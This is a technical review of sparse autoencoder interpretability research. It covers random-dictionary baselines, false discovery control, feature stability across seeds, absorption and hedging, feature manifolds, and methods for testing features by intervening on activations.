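The team ran four kinds of test. They measured explained variance and scored descriptions with a variant of detection that uses random inactive text. For probing, they picked the latent whose activity differed most between two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, and trained a simple classifier on that latent alone. For causal editing, they tried to change one fact without changing others. They replaced selected latent values at "Paris" with those from "Tokyo", then checked whether the model now placed Paris in Japan but still output that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and success at preserving the rest.

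These are the headline results for layer 12 of Gemma, with about 160 latents active:

| Test | Fully trained SAE | Best baseline | Which baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Description score | 0.90 | 0.87 | Soft-frozen decoder |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 | Frozen decoder |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | Soft-frozen decoder |

No single baseline achieved all of these scores, which is why the last column matters. For a BatchTopK SAE, the frozen decoder scored only 0.55 on editing and 0.57 on explained variance. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 on probing. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had description scores above 0.7, so the description test did detect the difference when the activation patterns were random.

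Korznikov and colleagues' claim that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs is too strong, given their own statistics. Across both networks, the fully trained SAE had significantly higher explained variance in all 30 comparisons with a frozen variant. It was also significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three training runs per variant, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two are equal.

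The editing scores from the other two sites, layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama, are even less informative. Every dictionary there scored between about 0.48 and 0.53. An edit that changes nothing should score 0 for changing the target and 1 for preserving the rest, which averages 0.5, so the close scores mostly show that the edits hardly worked with any dictionary. One frozen dictionary for Llama had failed outright, with an explained variance of 0 and probing accuracy no better than guessing, and it still scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for its fully trained counterpart.

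More generally, a tie between a trained dictionary and a frozen one may only mean that the metric is too noisy to detect a difference. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard suite of SAE tests. At one setting, two of its other metrics got worse during training, so an untrained SAE would score better on them than a trained one. Among variants of the Matryoshka type, the differences on most metrics other than reconstruction were smaller than the variation between training runs, though one set of probing tests and the editing score did carry a small signal.

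### How random is a soft-frozen direction?

The soft-frozen decoder supplies most of the headline results, but its directions are not random in the way the frozen ones are. A cosine similarity of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees. Write $d_0$ for a latent's starting direction, and $u$ for a perpendicular direction that training is free to choose, both of length 1. At the limit, the latent's direction is

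$$d = 0.8\, d_0 + 0.6\, u .$$

The squared lengths of the two parts are 0.64 and 0.36, so up to 36% of the squared length can lie in a learned direction. If $u$ points along one of the network's features, the latent has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that feature. The closest of 73,728 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.09.

Korznikov and colleagues, by contrast, calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted angle of any starting direction is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that the baseline must work by making tiny adjustments to nearly fixed random directions. But the calculation only rules out a latent that points exactly along the feature, so every latent could still be substantially aligned with one.

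The team also tried tighter limits. The table below compares the BatchTopK results at those limits with those for the fully frozen decoder, which is equivalent to a limit of 1.

| Minimum similarity to start | Largest learned share of squared length | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (frozen) | 0% | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 | 19% | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
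| 0.80 | 36% | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| No limit | 100% | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Korznikov and colleagues emphasise how little probing and editing change between 0.8 and 0.95. But the top row shows that allowing a learned part of at most 10% closes most of the gap between random directions and fully trained ones, both in editing and in explained variance. Much of the performance therefore appears to come from the learned part, and the editing result is poor evidence that random directions are as good as learned ones.

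Probing scores, by contrast, hardly depend on how far the decoder can move. With JumpReLU, the frozen decoder scored 0.70, the same as the fully trained SAE. This makes sense because probing uses only the latents' activity, which comes from a trained encoder, and the researcher picks the best of 73,728 latents for each concept. Description scores also depend only on when a latent is active, so neither test can show that the decoder's directions are ones the network itself uses.

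That conclusion still holds, and so does the one from the artificial data, that an SAE can reconstruct well while missing most of the features. The results don't support the stronger claim that training an SAE achieves nothing a random dictionary would not. The team doesn't make that claim, and describes the work as a criticism of evaluation methods. But one training run still gives a reason to worry about ordinary SAEs. After 5% of the steps, explained variance had reached 0.80, close to its final value of 0.86, while most decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points. Most of the improvement in reconstruction can evidently come before the directions have settled.

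The team recommends that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train all three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each test separately. That seems right to me only if the gaps are kept separate, because a large gap over the frozen encoder and no gap over the frozen decoder would suggest that the improvement comes from training the encoder.

### Controlling false discoveries

Testing a large dictionary can also produce many false positives. If a researcher tests 32,768 latents for a connection with some label at the usual 5% level, about 1,600 will pass by chance even if none is connected to it. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used a statistical method called model-X knockoffs. It aims to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the selected latents.

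The idea is to give every latent a fake twin, its knockoff. The knockoffs have to meet two conditions. Swapping any latents with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the activations unchanged, and the knockoffs must carry no information about the label beyond what the real latents carry. The researcher then fits one model that predicts the label from the latents and knockoffs together, and computes for each latent

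$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j| ,$$

where $\beta_j$ is the weight on the latent and $\tilde\beta_j$ the weight on its knockoff. If a latent adds nothing to the prediction, it is interchangeable with its knockoff, and $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of latents below $-t$ therefore estimates how many useless ones lie above $t$. The method selects latents above the smallest threshold $t$ for which

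$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q ,$$

and this keeps the false discovery rate at or below $q$.

Enkhbayar applied this to the smallest Pythia model and 4,096 sentences from film reviews with positive or negative labels. With $q = 0.1$, 129 of the 512 most active latents passed. By the formula, at most 11 latents can have been equally far below zero.

Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the latents carry real signal and the rest are noise or spurious. The method doesn't support the claim about the rest, because it limits false positives but not the number of real latents it misses. A latent for place names can be real even if it's useless for judging film reviews. The paper is also wrong to call the most negative latents "misleading", since useless latents should fall on both sides of zero.

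The guarantee depends on generating knockoffs from the right distribution. This study used a Gaussian approximation, a questionable fit for activations that are never negative and often zero. It also reports results from only one random seed, and another draw of knockoffs could select a different set of features.

Knockoffs test a narrower claim than a random dictionary does. They help establish that a latent carries information about a label, but random directions in a trained network's activations can carry such information too. A latent could therefore correctly pass a knockoff test without being one of the network's units.

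### When rejecting the nulls is not enough

A test might reject every null candidate and still tell us little about the candidates it accepts. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) examines both this failure and tests that accept null candidates. Its clearest example comes from physics. Scientists often look for a reduced description of a complicated system, and require that the future values of the reduced variables be predictable from their current values. Mapping every state to zero meets this requirement exactly, since zero is always followed by zero. This empty description passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. A second requirement, that the description preserve quantities chosen in advance, rejected it every time.

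Something similar happens when researchers test a proposed map from one language model's activations to another's. Linear CKA, a popular similarity score, compares the two sets of activations without using the map, so rotating the map at random ruins it but leaves the score unchanged. A test that accepted a map if either CKA or the map's prediction accuracy exceeded 0.5 let through 12 of 20 null candidates. A second test perturbed one model, used the map to carry the perturbation to the other, and compared the effects on the two models' outputs. It rejected all 20 nulls and accepted the genuine map for all four pairs of models.

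For SAEs, the study tested enrichment, meaning how many times more often a particular next token appears when a latent is active than in general. Candidates needed a ratio above 4 to pass. All 16 null candidates, which included random directions and noisy copies of real latents, failed. But they were easy to reject, since none scored above 1.2, while the latents used to make the noisy copies had scored between 137 and 187.

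The researchers then took 150 of the most enriched latents from each of four SAEs and removed each latent's contribution from the network. They compared the rise in prediction loss where the latent's token came next, $\Delta L_C$, with the rise elsewhere, $\Delta L_{\neg C}$:

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_C - \Delta L_{\neg C}}{\text{standard error of the difference}}$$

A latent counted as supported if $S$ exceeded 1.96 and the loss on its own token rose. Because removing any active latent may do some damage, the same test was also run on control latents with similar activity but different associated tokens. Of the 405 testable latents, 45% were supported, compared with 0.5% of the controls. Enrichment is therefore useful evidence that a latent has the expected specific effect, but more than half of the tested latents that passed the enrichment test did not show it.

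The researchers changed the analysis after seeing the results of an initial run, which had given 46% against 7%. They also excluded 191 latents because their tokens were too rare in the test text, and counting these as failures would lower the 45% to 31%. Of the 191, 118 were associated with the "send" in "Townsend", which appeared 140 times in one article and never in the held-out test text.

The researchers also checked the ablation test by removing directions that ought to matter for predicting a given token, which they identified using the gradient of the network's output. In the two SAEs for the smaller Pythia model, the test detected 90% of these directions. In one layer of the larger model it detected only 7%, and removing the direction usually hurt other predictions more than the intended one, so low support in that layer is weak evidence about the latents. The results also depended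 on the choice of intervention. When the researchers added latents in places where they were normally inactive, 100 of the 222 that had failed the ablation test helped predict their token, though this experiment had no matched controls.

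## Whether a dictionary finds the network's own features

Two dictionaries fitted to the same activations could both pass every comparison with a random dictionary and still have different latents. They can't both be complete lists of the network's own features, and the scores would not show which latents to trust.

Reconstruction alone can't settle the matter. If directions $D$ and activity $z$ give $x = Dz$, then for any invertible matrix $R$

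$$x = (DR)(R^{-1}z),$$

so the directions $DR$ reconstruct $x$ equally well. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, because $R^{-1}z$ will usually have few zeros. The hope behind SAEs is that only one dictionary keeps the activity sparse on every input.

### When there is only one sparse answer

It is easier to find only the features' activity when their directions are already known. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) gives the classical condition for this problem to have a unique solution. A set of directions is linearly dependent if one of them is a weighted sum of the others, and the spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set. If at most $m$ features are active on any input and the spark is greater than $2m$, each vector has only one possible code, or list of feature activities. If two different codes $z$ and $z'$ gave the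 same vector, then $D(z - z') = 0$, where $D$ is the matrix of directions. Since $z - z'$ has at most $2m$ non-zero entries, some set of $2m$ or fewer directions would be dependent, which contradicts the condition.

Computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable, so theorists use stand-ins such as low coherence, which means no two directions have a high cosine similarity.

When the directions are unknown too, the data also has to be varied enough, because no method can separate two features that always occur together in the same proportions. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves that features are identifiable even if their number is unknown, provided that, among other conditions, few features are active on each input, their directions are nearly perpendicular, and there are at least as many examples as features.

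Language model activations may break any of these conditions. Some concepts rarely occur apart, and nobody knows how many features are active at once or how much their directions overlap. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes another problem, which is that the SAE's encoder is probably too simple to compute the codes that the guarantees are about.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, proved a guarantee for a simple kind of SAE, but only in the limit where two features are almost never active together. In one of their examples, two features that point in exactly opposite directions are active together at 1.0 and 0.8, so the activation vector contains only the difference, 0.2. The SAE reconstructs this vector perfectly but gives activities of 0.2 and 0. No other encoder could do better on that vector, because it no longer contains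 the original values.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) points out that such guarantees rest on specific assumptions about the data. These assumptions are sufficient conditions, so an SAE might still find the right features when they don't hold, but it takes experiments to find out whether it does.

### Changing only the random seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) fitted two SAEs to the sixth MLP of Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in their random starting weights.

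Latents come in no particular order, so the researchers used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They paired the latents once by encoder vectors and once by decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings matched it to the same latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

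A latent without a counterpart, called an orphan, isn't necessarily an artefact, because each SAE might have found a different part of a long list of real features. But with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had an independent 42% chance of appearing in each of the others, only about 1% would have had no counterpart ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$). So some latents seem to appear in nearly every run, while others rarely appear in more than one.

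Descriptions of latents found with more seeds had higher detection scores on average, but many orphans' descriptions scored well too. One orphan was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Its partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of about 0.1 with it and responded to fragments of longer words.

The overlap fell as dictionaries grew and rose with longer training. TopK SAEs recovered the most known features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, but their overlap was lower than that of ReLU SAEs with a sparsity penalty, so a more stable dictionary is evidently not always more correct.

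Agreement between dictionaries can also be misleading. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. An earlier study's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers probably depended on that shared seed. SAEs trained from different seeds could also learn the same wrong features if the training objective rewards them.

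### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Latents depart from the expected features in three known ways. All three result from the training objective and the dictionary size, so training with a different seed won't fix them.

Feature splitting happens when a larger dictionary replaces one latent with several narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two latents for the first letter L in a Gemma Scope SAE, one active on tokens with a lowercase "l" and the other on tokens with a capital "L". Two latents can reconstruct both kinds of token more accurately than one, and each token still activates only one of them. The split does little harm because the pair still identifies the letter, but it means the dictionary's size partly determines what counts as a single unit.

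Absorption is worse because it leaves gaps in a latent that looks sound. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" along a direction $s$ and the word "short" along a direction $t$, perpendicular and both of length 1. The token "sand" gives the vector $s$ (ignoring its other features), and "short" gives $s + t$. Here are two dictionaries that reconstruct both tokens perfectly:

| | Separate latents | After absorption |
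|---|---|---|
| Direction of the S latent | $s$ | $s$ |
| Direction of the "short" latent | $t$ | $s + t$ |
| Active on "sand" | S latent | S latent |
| Active on "short" | both latents | "short" latent only |
| Sparsity penalty on "sand" | 1 | 1 |
| Sparsity penalty on "short" | 2 | $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.4$ |

The S latent can stay inactive on "short" if its encoder vector is $s - t$, since the dot product is then 1 for "sand" and 0 for "short". Absorption therefore lowers the penalty without increasing the error. The merged latent for reviews of Paris restaurants took up an extra place in the dictionary, so it was worthwhile only if the combination was common. Absorption needs no extra place, because "short" never occurs without its first letter. A TopK SAE has no penalty, but it limits how many latents can be active, and absorption frees one of them for something else.

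Chanin and colleagues found this case in Gemma-2-2B. Latent 6510 of one SAE looked like a detector for tokens that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is at most 1, was 0.81. Yet it was inactive on "short", where latent 1085 was active. The team also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns the direction for "starts with S" from labelled examples. Latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with that direction, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it was active about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction.

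To check that this mattered, they prompted the model to name the first letter of "short" and ablated one latent at a time. Latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. After they removed the probe's direction from it, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. They detected absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity didn't eliminate it. A latent used to monitor a model for deception could have similar gaps.

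Reconstruction error causes hedging in dictionaries with too few latents. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies an SAE with a single latent for two perpendicular features, where $f_2$ is active only if $f_1$ is. In one case, $f_1$ is active alone on 30% of inputs and with $f_2$ on another 10%. A latent pointing along $f_1$ misses $f_2$, which gives an average squared error of 0.10. The best single direction is about $f_1 + 0.3 f_2$, which lowers the error to 0.07. This direction adds a small error when $f_1$ is active alone but reduces the error when both features are active. If the features are negatively correlated, the latent includes a negative component of $f_2$ instead.

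To look for hedging in real SAEs, the team added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of features that the new latents now represented, their directions should shift along those of the new latents. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with 128 to 65,536 latents, the old latents shifted more along the new directions than along random ones, and the shift was much larger in the smaller dictionaries. Shrinking a dictionary to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging. Matryoshka SAEs have the same tradeoff because their inner levels are in effect very small dictionaries.

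### A latent that points the right way but stays inactive

Tests on artificial data often compare only the decoder's directions with the true ones. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) also checked whether the latents that pass this comparison are active when they should be.

Bal trained a toy network to store 32 features in 8 dimensions. Each feature was absent from 95% of inputs, and some mattered more to the training objective than others. The network dropped the 10 least important and represented the other 22. Bal then fitted TopK SAEs with 128 latents, matched each feature to the latent with the closest direction, and presented the feature alone 500 times. These are the results for two SAEs with different numbers of active latents:

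| Active latents | Features matched at 0.90 or above | Matched latent never active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 22 of 22 | 2 |
| 13 | 18 of 22 | 3 |

The five silent latents had cosine similarities between 0.986 and 0.9998, so even an almost perfect match in direction doesn't guarantee that a latent will activate. Bal traced all five to pairs of features that the network had stored in opposite directions. Features 1 and 8, for example, had a cosine similarity of −0.9998. The SAE used one latent for both, pointing along feature 1, and the ReLU kept it inactive whenever feature 8 was present. The score ignored the sign of the similarity, so the latent counted as a match for both features. The scoring is therefore partly at fault, and a test that took the sign into account would have rejected these matches. The shared latent is still useful for interventions, because setting it to a negative value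 raised feature 8 in the network's output and barely affected the other features.

The paper's abstract wrongly states that up to 77% of features passing the 0.90 bar were "causally inert". The figure is based on all 22 matched latents in an earlier run of the SAE with 13 active latents. Seventeen of them stayed inactive, but Bal mentions only one of those 17 as having passed the bar. In the earlier runs, such SAEs matched only about 11% of the features, compared with 18 of 22 in the later run. Bal attributes the change in the counts to retraining, which led to different weights. Because the rate is so unstable, it is weak evidence about other SAEs.

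Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small, using 83 concepts and a lower threshold of 0.5. Only seven concepts had a latent that passed. One of those latents was never active on its concept, but seven cases are too few to estimate a rate.

### Board games

With toy data, researchers know the correct features, but these may not resemble what real networks learn. Models trained on board games are a useful compromise. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses one small transformer trained on 16 million human chess games and another trained on 20 million random Othello games. Both were trained only on lists of moves. They need to keep track of the board to predict legal moves, and linear probes can recover the board from their activations almost perfectly.

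The team listed every fact of the form "there is a white knight on f3", which comes to 768 facts for chess and 128 for Othello. Coverage takes the latent that best detects each fact and averages their F1 scores. Reconstruction measures how well the latents reproduce whole boards. For this, the team kept each latent that had a precision of at least 95% for some fact in 1,000 games, and predicted the fact in 1,000 new games whenever such a latent was active. The best scores were:

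| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Unlike description scores, these measures clearly separate trained networks from random ones. They also separated SAEs of different sizes that had looked equally good on the usual reconstruction measures.

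Coverage and reconstruction differ because the latents together contain most of the board, but usually no single latent matches a single fact. For example, a latent for a common arrangement of pieces would reliably indicate each piece in it, but would miss most of the other positions where that piece stands on that square. This may be a fault of the SAEs, or it may be how the network represents the board, since the researchers chose the list of facts and a probe shows only that a fact can be read from the activations.

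### The case for atomic features

Because latents are unstable, some researchers doubt that a network has one correct set of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that such a set could exist and still produce much of this instability.

They assume that every activation vector is exactly a sum of at most $K$ out of $M$ fixed directions, with non-negative strengths. These directions are the true features, which they call atoms. They also assume that different sparse codes never give nearly the same vector, and that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, with strengths varied enough to fill the space those atoms span. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other exact dictionary of this kind can represent every activation vector with fewer than $K$ directions at a time. One with fewer than $M$ directions in total must sometimes use at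 least $2K$ at once, and any other with exactly $M$ must sometimes use more than $K$. The atoms are therefore the only such dictionary with $M$ or fewer directions that never uses more than $K$ at once.

Real dictionaries are approximate and probably too small, so the team proved a second result for those. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active. A dictionary with $m$ latents recovers atom $i$ if

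$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j>m} p_j ,$$

where the atoms run from most to least common and $C$ is a constant. An atom is safe, in other words, if it is common enough compared with all the atoms for which there is no room. The result assumes that no atom nearly always brings another with it, that the SAE's sparsity matches $K$, and that its error is within a constant factor of the best possible. The guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall with the square of an atom's rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, which for 131,072 latents is about 360 times some constant. The team's simulations recovered a much larger share.

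The theory predicts that many latents in a small dictionary will persist in every larger one, and that dictionaries fitted on different data will share latents. With a further proof for hierarchies, it also predicts that large enough dictionaries will contain latents for both general and specific features. The team tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents:

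- About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, in each of the five larger dictionaries.
- Dictionaries fitted on different datasets shared 26–59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the overlap was at most 15%.
- For word prefixes, cities and biological species, the latents at every level of the hierarchy were most accurate in the two largest sizes.

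The best latent for the prefix "a" was active on 96% of inputs with the prefix "ab" in the smallest dictionary, 24% at 2,048 latents and 95% at 131,072. The team explains the dip with an example about pets. A dictionary with one latent for pets, dogs and cats will blend all three, which amounts to hedging. With two, it will have "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", but no latent for pets in general. With three, it can have one for each. In the prefix data, the dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest, so too tight a limit on the number of active latents may cause much of the splitting.

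This seems to conflict with Chanin and colleagues, who produced absorption in a toy SAE that had enough latents to give every feature its own. The results differ partly because of what each group assumed about feature strengths. In Chanin and colleagues' toy data, every active feature had a strength of 1, so the "short" latent could also supply exactly the right amount of "starts with S". If "short" were sometimes active at 1.5 while "starts with S" stayed at 1, the "short" latent would supply too much "starts with S", and the "starts with S" latent couldn't subtract the excess because its activity can't be negative. Peng and colleagues assume that specific features are sometimes stronger than general ones, which would have to be tested in language models.

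The results are encouraging, but they don't establish that atoms exist. The theory doesn't give a value for $C$, so it predicts that some latents will persist but not how many, and it is compatible with the low overlap between seeds that Paulo and Belrose found. A latent could also persist because the objective rewards the same distortion at every size. The team has not yet tested the predictions on residual streams, where most of the problems with SAEs have arisen.

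### Features that are curves or surfaces

All of this assumes that each feature is a single direction. Some may be manifolds, meaning curves or surfaces along which a property varies continuously. For example, a network could represent hues as points on a circle, since they run from red through yellow, green and blue back to red.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways an SAE can capture a circle: globally, with a few latents that span its plane, or locally, with many latents that each cover a short arc. For a circle of colours, the local latents would have sensible descriptions such as "orange" and "turquoise", but the number of colours and the boundaries between them would come from the SAE.

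If the data is spread evenly around the circle and each latent covers an arc, rotating all the arcs by the same angle gives an equally good fit. Two seeds could therefore produce dictionaries whose latents have few close matches, even though both capture the circle correctly. It would be better to compare the planes that groups of latents span.

Manifolds could also use up a dictionary's latents. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) found that an SAE fitted to points on a circle could keep reducing its loss by dividing the circle among dozens of latents. Suppose that $n$ latents on a manifold bring its loss down to $n^{-\beta}$, and that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, adding a latent to a common manifold eventually reduces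 the loss more than adding one for a new, rare feature. In a simulation with one such manifold and otherwise ordinary features, a dictionary with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

The team doesn't know whether this happens in real networks, because nobody has measured $\alpha$ or $\beta$ in them. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped dividing the manifold early. In that case, the problem would be slight.

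Peng and colleagues reply that manifolds are compatible with atoms. If the strengths of a few ordinary features vary together in the right way, the activations trace out a curve even though each feature has its own fixed direction. They found small sets of latents that reproduced such curves for dates and colours. A curve in the activations alone therefore does not show whether the network has one continuous feature or several ordinary ones.

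## Testing what a feature does by intervening on it

Researchers test which of a network's features affect a given output by editing the activations while the network processes an input and measuring how the output changes. Even a complete list of the features would not show this.

### Four ways to edit a latent

Suppose an input produces the activation vector $x$, and a latent with direction $d$ has activity $z$ on that input. A researcher can replace $x$ with any of the vectors below and let the later layers run as usual.

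| Edit | New vector | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the latent's contribution | $x - z\,d$ | Does the output need this latent? |
| Erase its whole direction | $x - \dfrac{x \cdot d}{\lVert d \rVert^2}\, d$ | Does the output need anything that lies along $d$? |
| Clamp it to a chosen value $c$ | $x + (c - z)\,d$ | Is the latent enough to produce the effect? |
| Copy its value $z'$ from another input | $x + (z' - z)\,d$ | Does it carry the information that differs between the inputs? |

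Subtraction removes only what this latent adds, while erasure also removes whatever other latents add along the same direction, so the two can give different results. In the absorption example, the latent for words starting with S was inactive on "short" because a latent for "short" had taken over representing the first letter. Subtracting the S latent's contribution there changes nothing, since $z = 0$, but erasing its direction removes the first-letter information.

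Clamping a latent to zero is the same as subtracting its contribution. Clamping it to its average, known as mean ablation, is less disruptive when the latent is nearly always active, because zero would be an abnormal value for it. To test whether a latent is enough to produce an effect, researchers clamp it to a high value on text where it is normally inactive. Korznikov and colleagues used copying, also known as patching, to make the model place Paris in Japan.

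The effect of an edit is the difference $F(x_{\text{edited}}) - F(x)$, where $F$ is a measure of the output. A common choice is a token's logit, the raw score that the model turns into a probability. If the other logits stay the same, lowering a token's logit by 1 divides its odds by about 2.7. Other studies use task accuracy or the rise in prediction loss. Researchers also need to report where they made the edit, since a latent active on an early token can affect the prediction at the end of the text.

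### A perfect predictor whose removal changes nothing

Suppose a network stores the same information twice. Its activations $h_1$ and $h_2$ are both 1 when a text mentions Paris and 0 otherwise. Latent A tracks $h_1$ and latent B tracks $h_2$, so each predicts mentions of Paris perfectly. The table shows the logit for "France" under two rules that the later layers might follow.

| Text | Edit | Logit if the rule is $4h_2$ | Logit if the rule is $4\max(h_1, h_2)$ |
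|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions Paris | None | 4 | 4 |
| Mentions Paris | Remove A | 4 | 4 |
| Mentions Paris | Remove B | 0 | 4 |
| Mentions Paris | Remove both | 0 | 0 |
| Does not mention Paris | None | 0 | 0 |
| Does not mention Paris | Set A to 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Does not mention Paris | Set B to 1 | 4 | 4 |

Removing A has no effect under either rule. Under $4h_2$, the later layers never use A. Under $4\max(h_1, h_2)$, they do use A, but B alone produces the same output. Setting A to 1 in other text distinguishes the two cases, as does removing B first and then A.

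Ordinary text can't tell them apart, because $h_1$ and $h_2$ are always equal there and both rules give the same output. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, use a similar two-copy example and prove a general version of the point. Take any function $F$ that matches the observed outputs, and add a second term:

$$F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1),$$

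where $x_1$ is one of the observed activation vectors and $\zeta$ is perpendicular to every difference between observed vectors. The second term is zero on all the data, but an edit with a component along $\zeta$ can make it any size. So unless an edit stays within the directions in which the observed activations vary, no statistic computed from activations and outputs alone determines its effect. That includes correlations and the weights of linear probes.

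In the experiments, nearly all of the typical edit lay outside the directions in which the prompts varied. But each comparison used at most eleven prompts, which can vary in at most ten directions, so larger samples might cover more of the edit.

### Predicting an effect before making the edit

Researchers with access to the weights can avoid this limit by using the gradient $\nabla F$, which says how fast the output changes as each activation changes. For an edit that adds $\Delta(x)$ to the activations, the predicted average effect is

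$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(x) \cdot \nabla F(x)\right],$$

and it takes one backward pass through the network per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared this prediction with one from a linear probe that estimates the output from the latent's activity at the last token. They used four language models and eleven tasks, including country capitals, antonyms and subtraction.

The median gradient prediction was only 3–5% of the size of the probe's. When removing a single latent had some effect, the gradient predicted the sign of that effect correctly in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe did worse than chance partly because it predicted no change for latents that were active only on earlier tokens, which the team counted as a wrong sign. The gradient also matched the effect of very small edits almost exactly, but this is close to the definition of a gradient. Its sign was nearly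 always right even for edits as large as the latent's highest observed activity, which is more informative. At five times that size, most predictions were off by more than half the actual effect.

Researchers often pick latents to edit by how well they predict a behaviour, but this can miss the latents that affect it most. In 28 comparisons across the four models, the gradient ranked the most effective latent first 16 times, a published feature-importance score 3 times, and the probe's weight once. Given a prompt beginning "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the latent with the highest importance score barely changed this, but removing the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403 with an edit a quarter of the size. The team chose this example after seeing the results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

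### What can distort the result

An edit can push activations outside their normal range, where later layers may respond in ways they never do on real text. If clamping a latent to ten times its usual maximum produces nonsense, that is weak evidence about the latent's normal role. Researchers can reduce this risk by trying several sizes of edit and using values the latent takes on real inputs.

The part of $x$ that the dictionary failed to rebuild causes another problem. Call it $r = x - \hat{x}$. If a researcher replaces $x$ with the edited reconstruction $\hat{x} - z\,d$, the output changes both because the latent is gone and because $r$ is gone. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, avoid this in two ways. In some experiments they add $r$ back, which gives

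$$\hat{x} - z\,d + r = x - z\,d .$$

In other work, researchers compare the edited reconstruction with the unedited one, so $r$ is missing from both. This isolates the latent's effect, but in a network that is already slightly impaired.

The two copies of Paris were in the same layer, but a later layer can also compensate for an edit by producing a larger output when information is missing. Researchers can detect this by holding later components at their pre-edit values. If the edit's effect then grows, those components had been compensating.

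Finally, an ablation needs matched controls, as in the study of enriched latents. The control latents should at least be active about as often and as strongly as the latent being tested.

### The patching illusion

An edit can produce exactly the expected output by a route the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A network with three neurons is enough to show how it works. For an input $x$, now a single number, the neurons have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

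$$y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x .$$

Only the third neuron carries $x$ to the output. The first neuron also contains $x$, but the output does not depend on it. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero.

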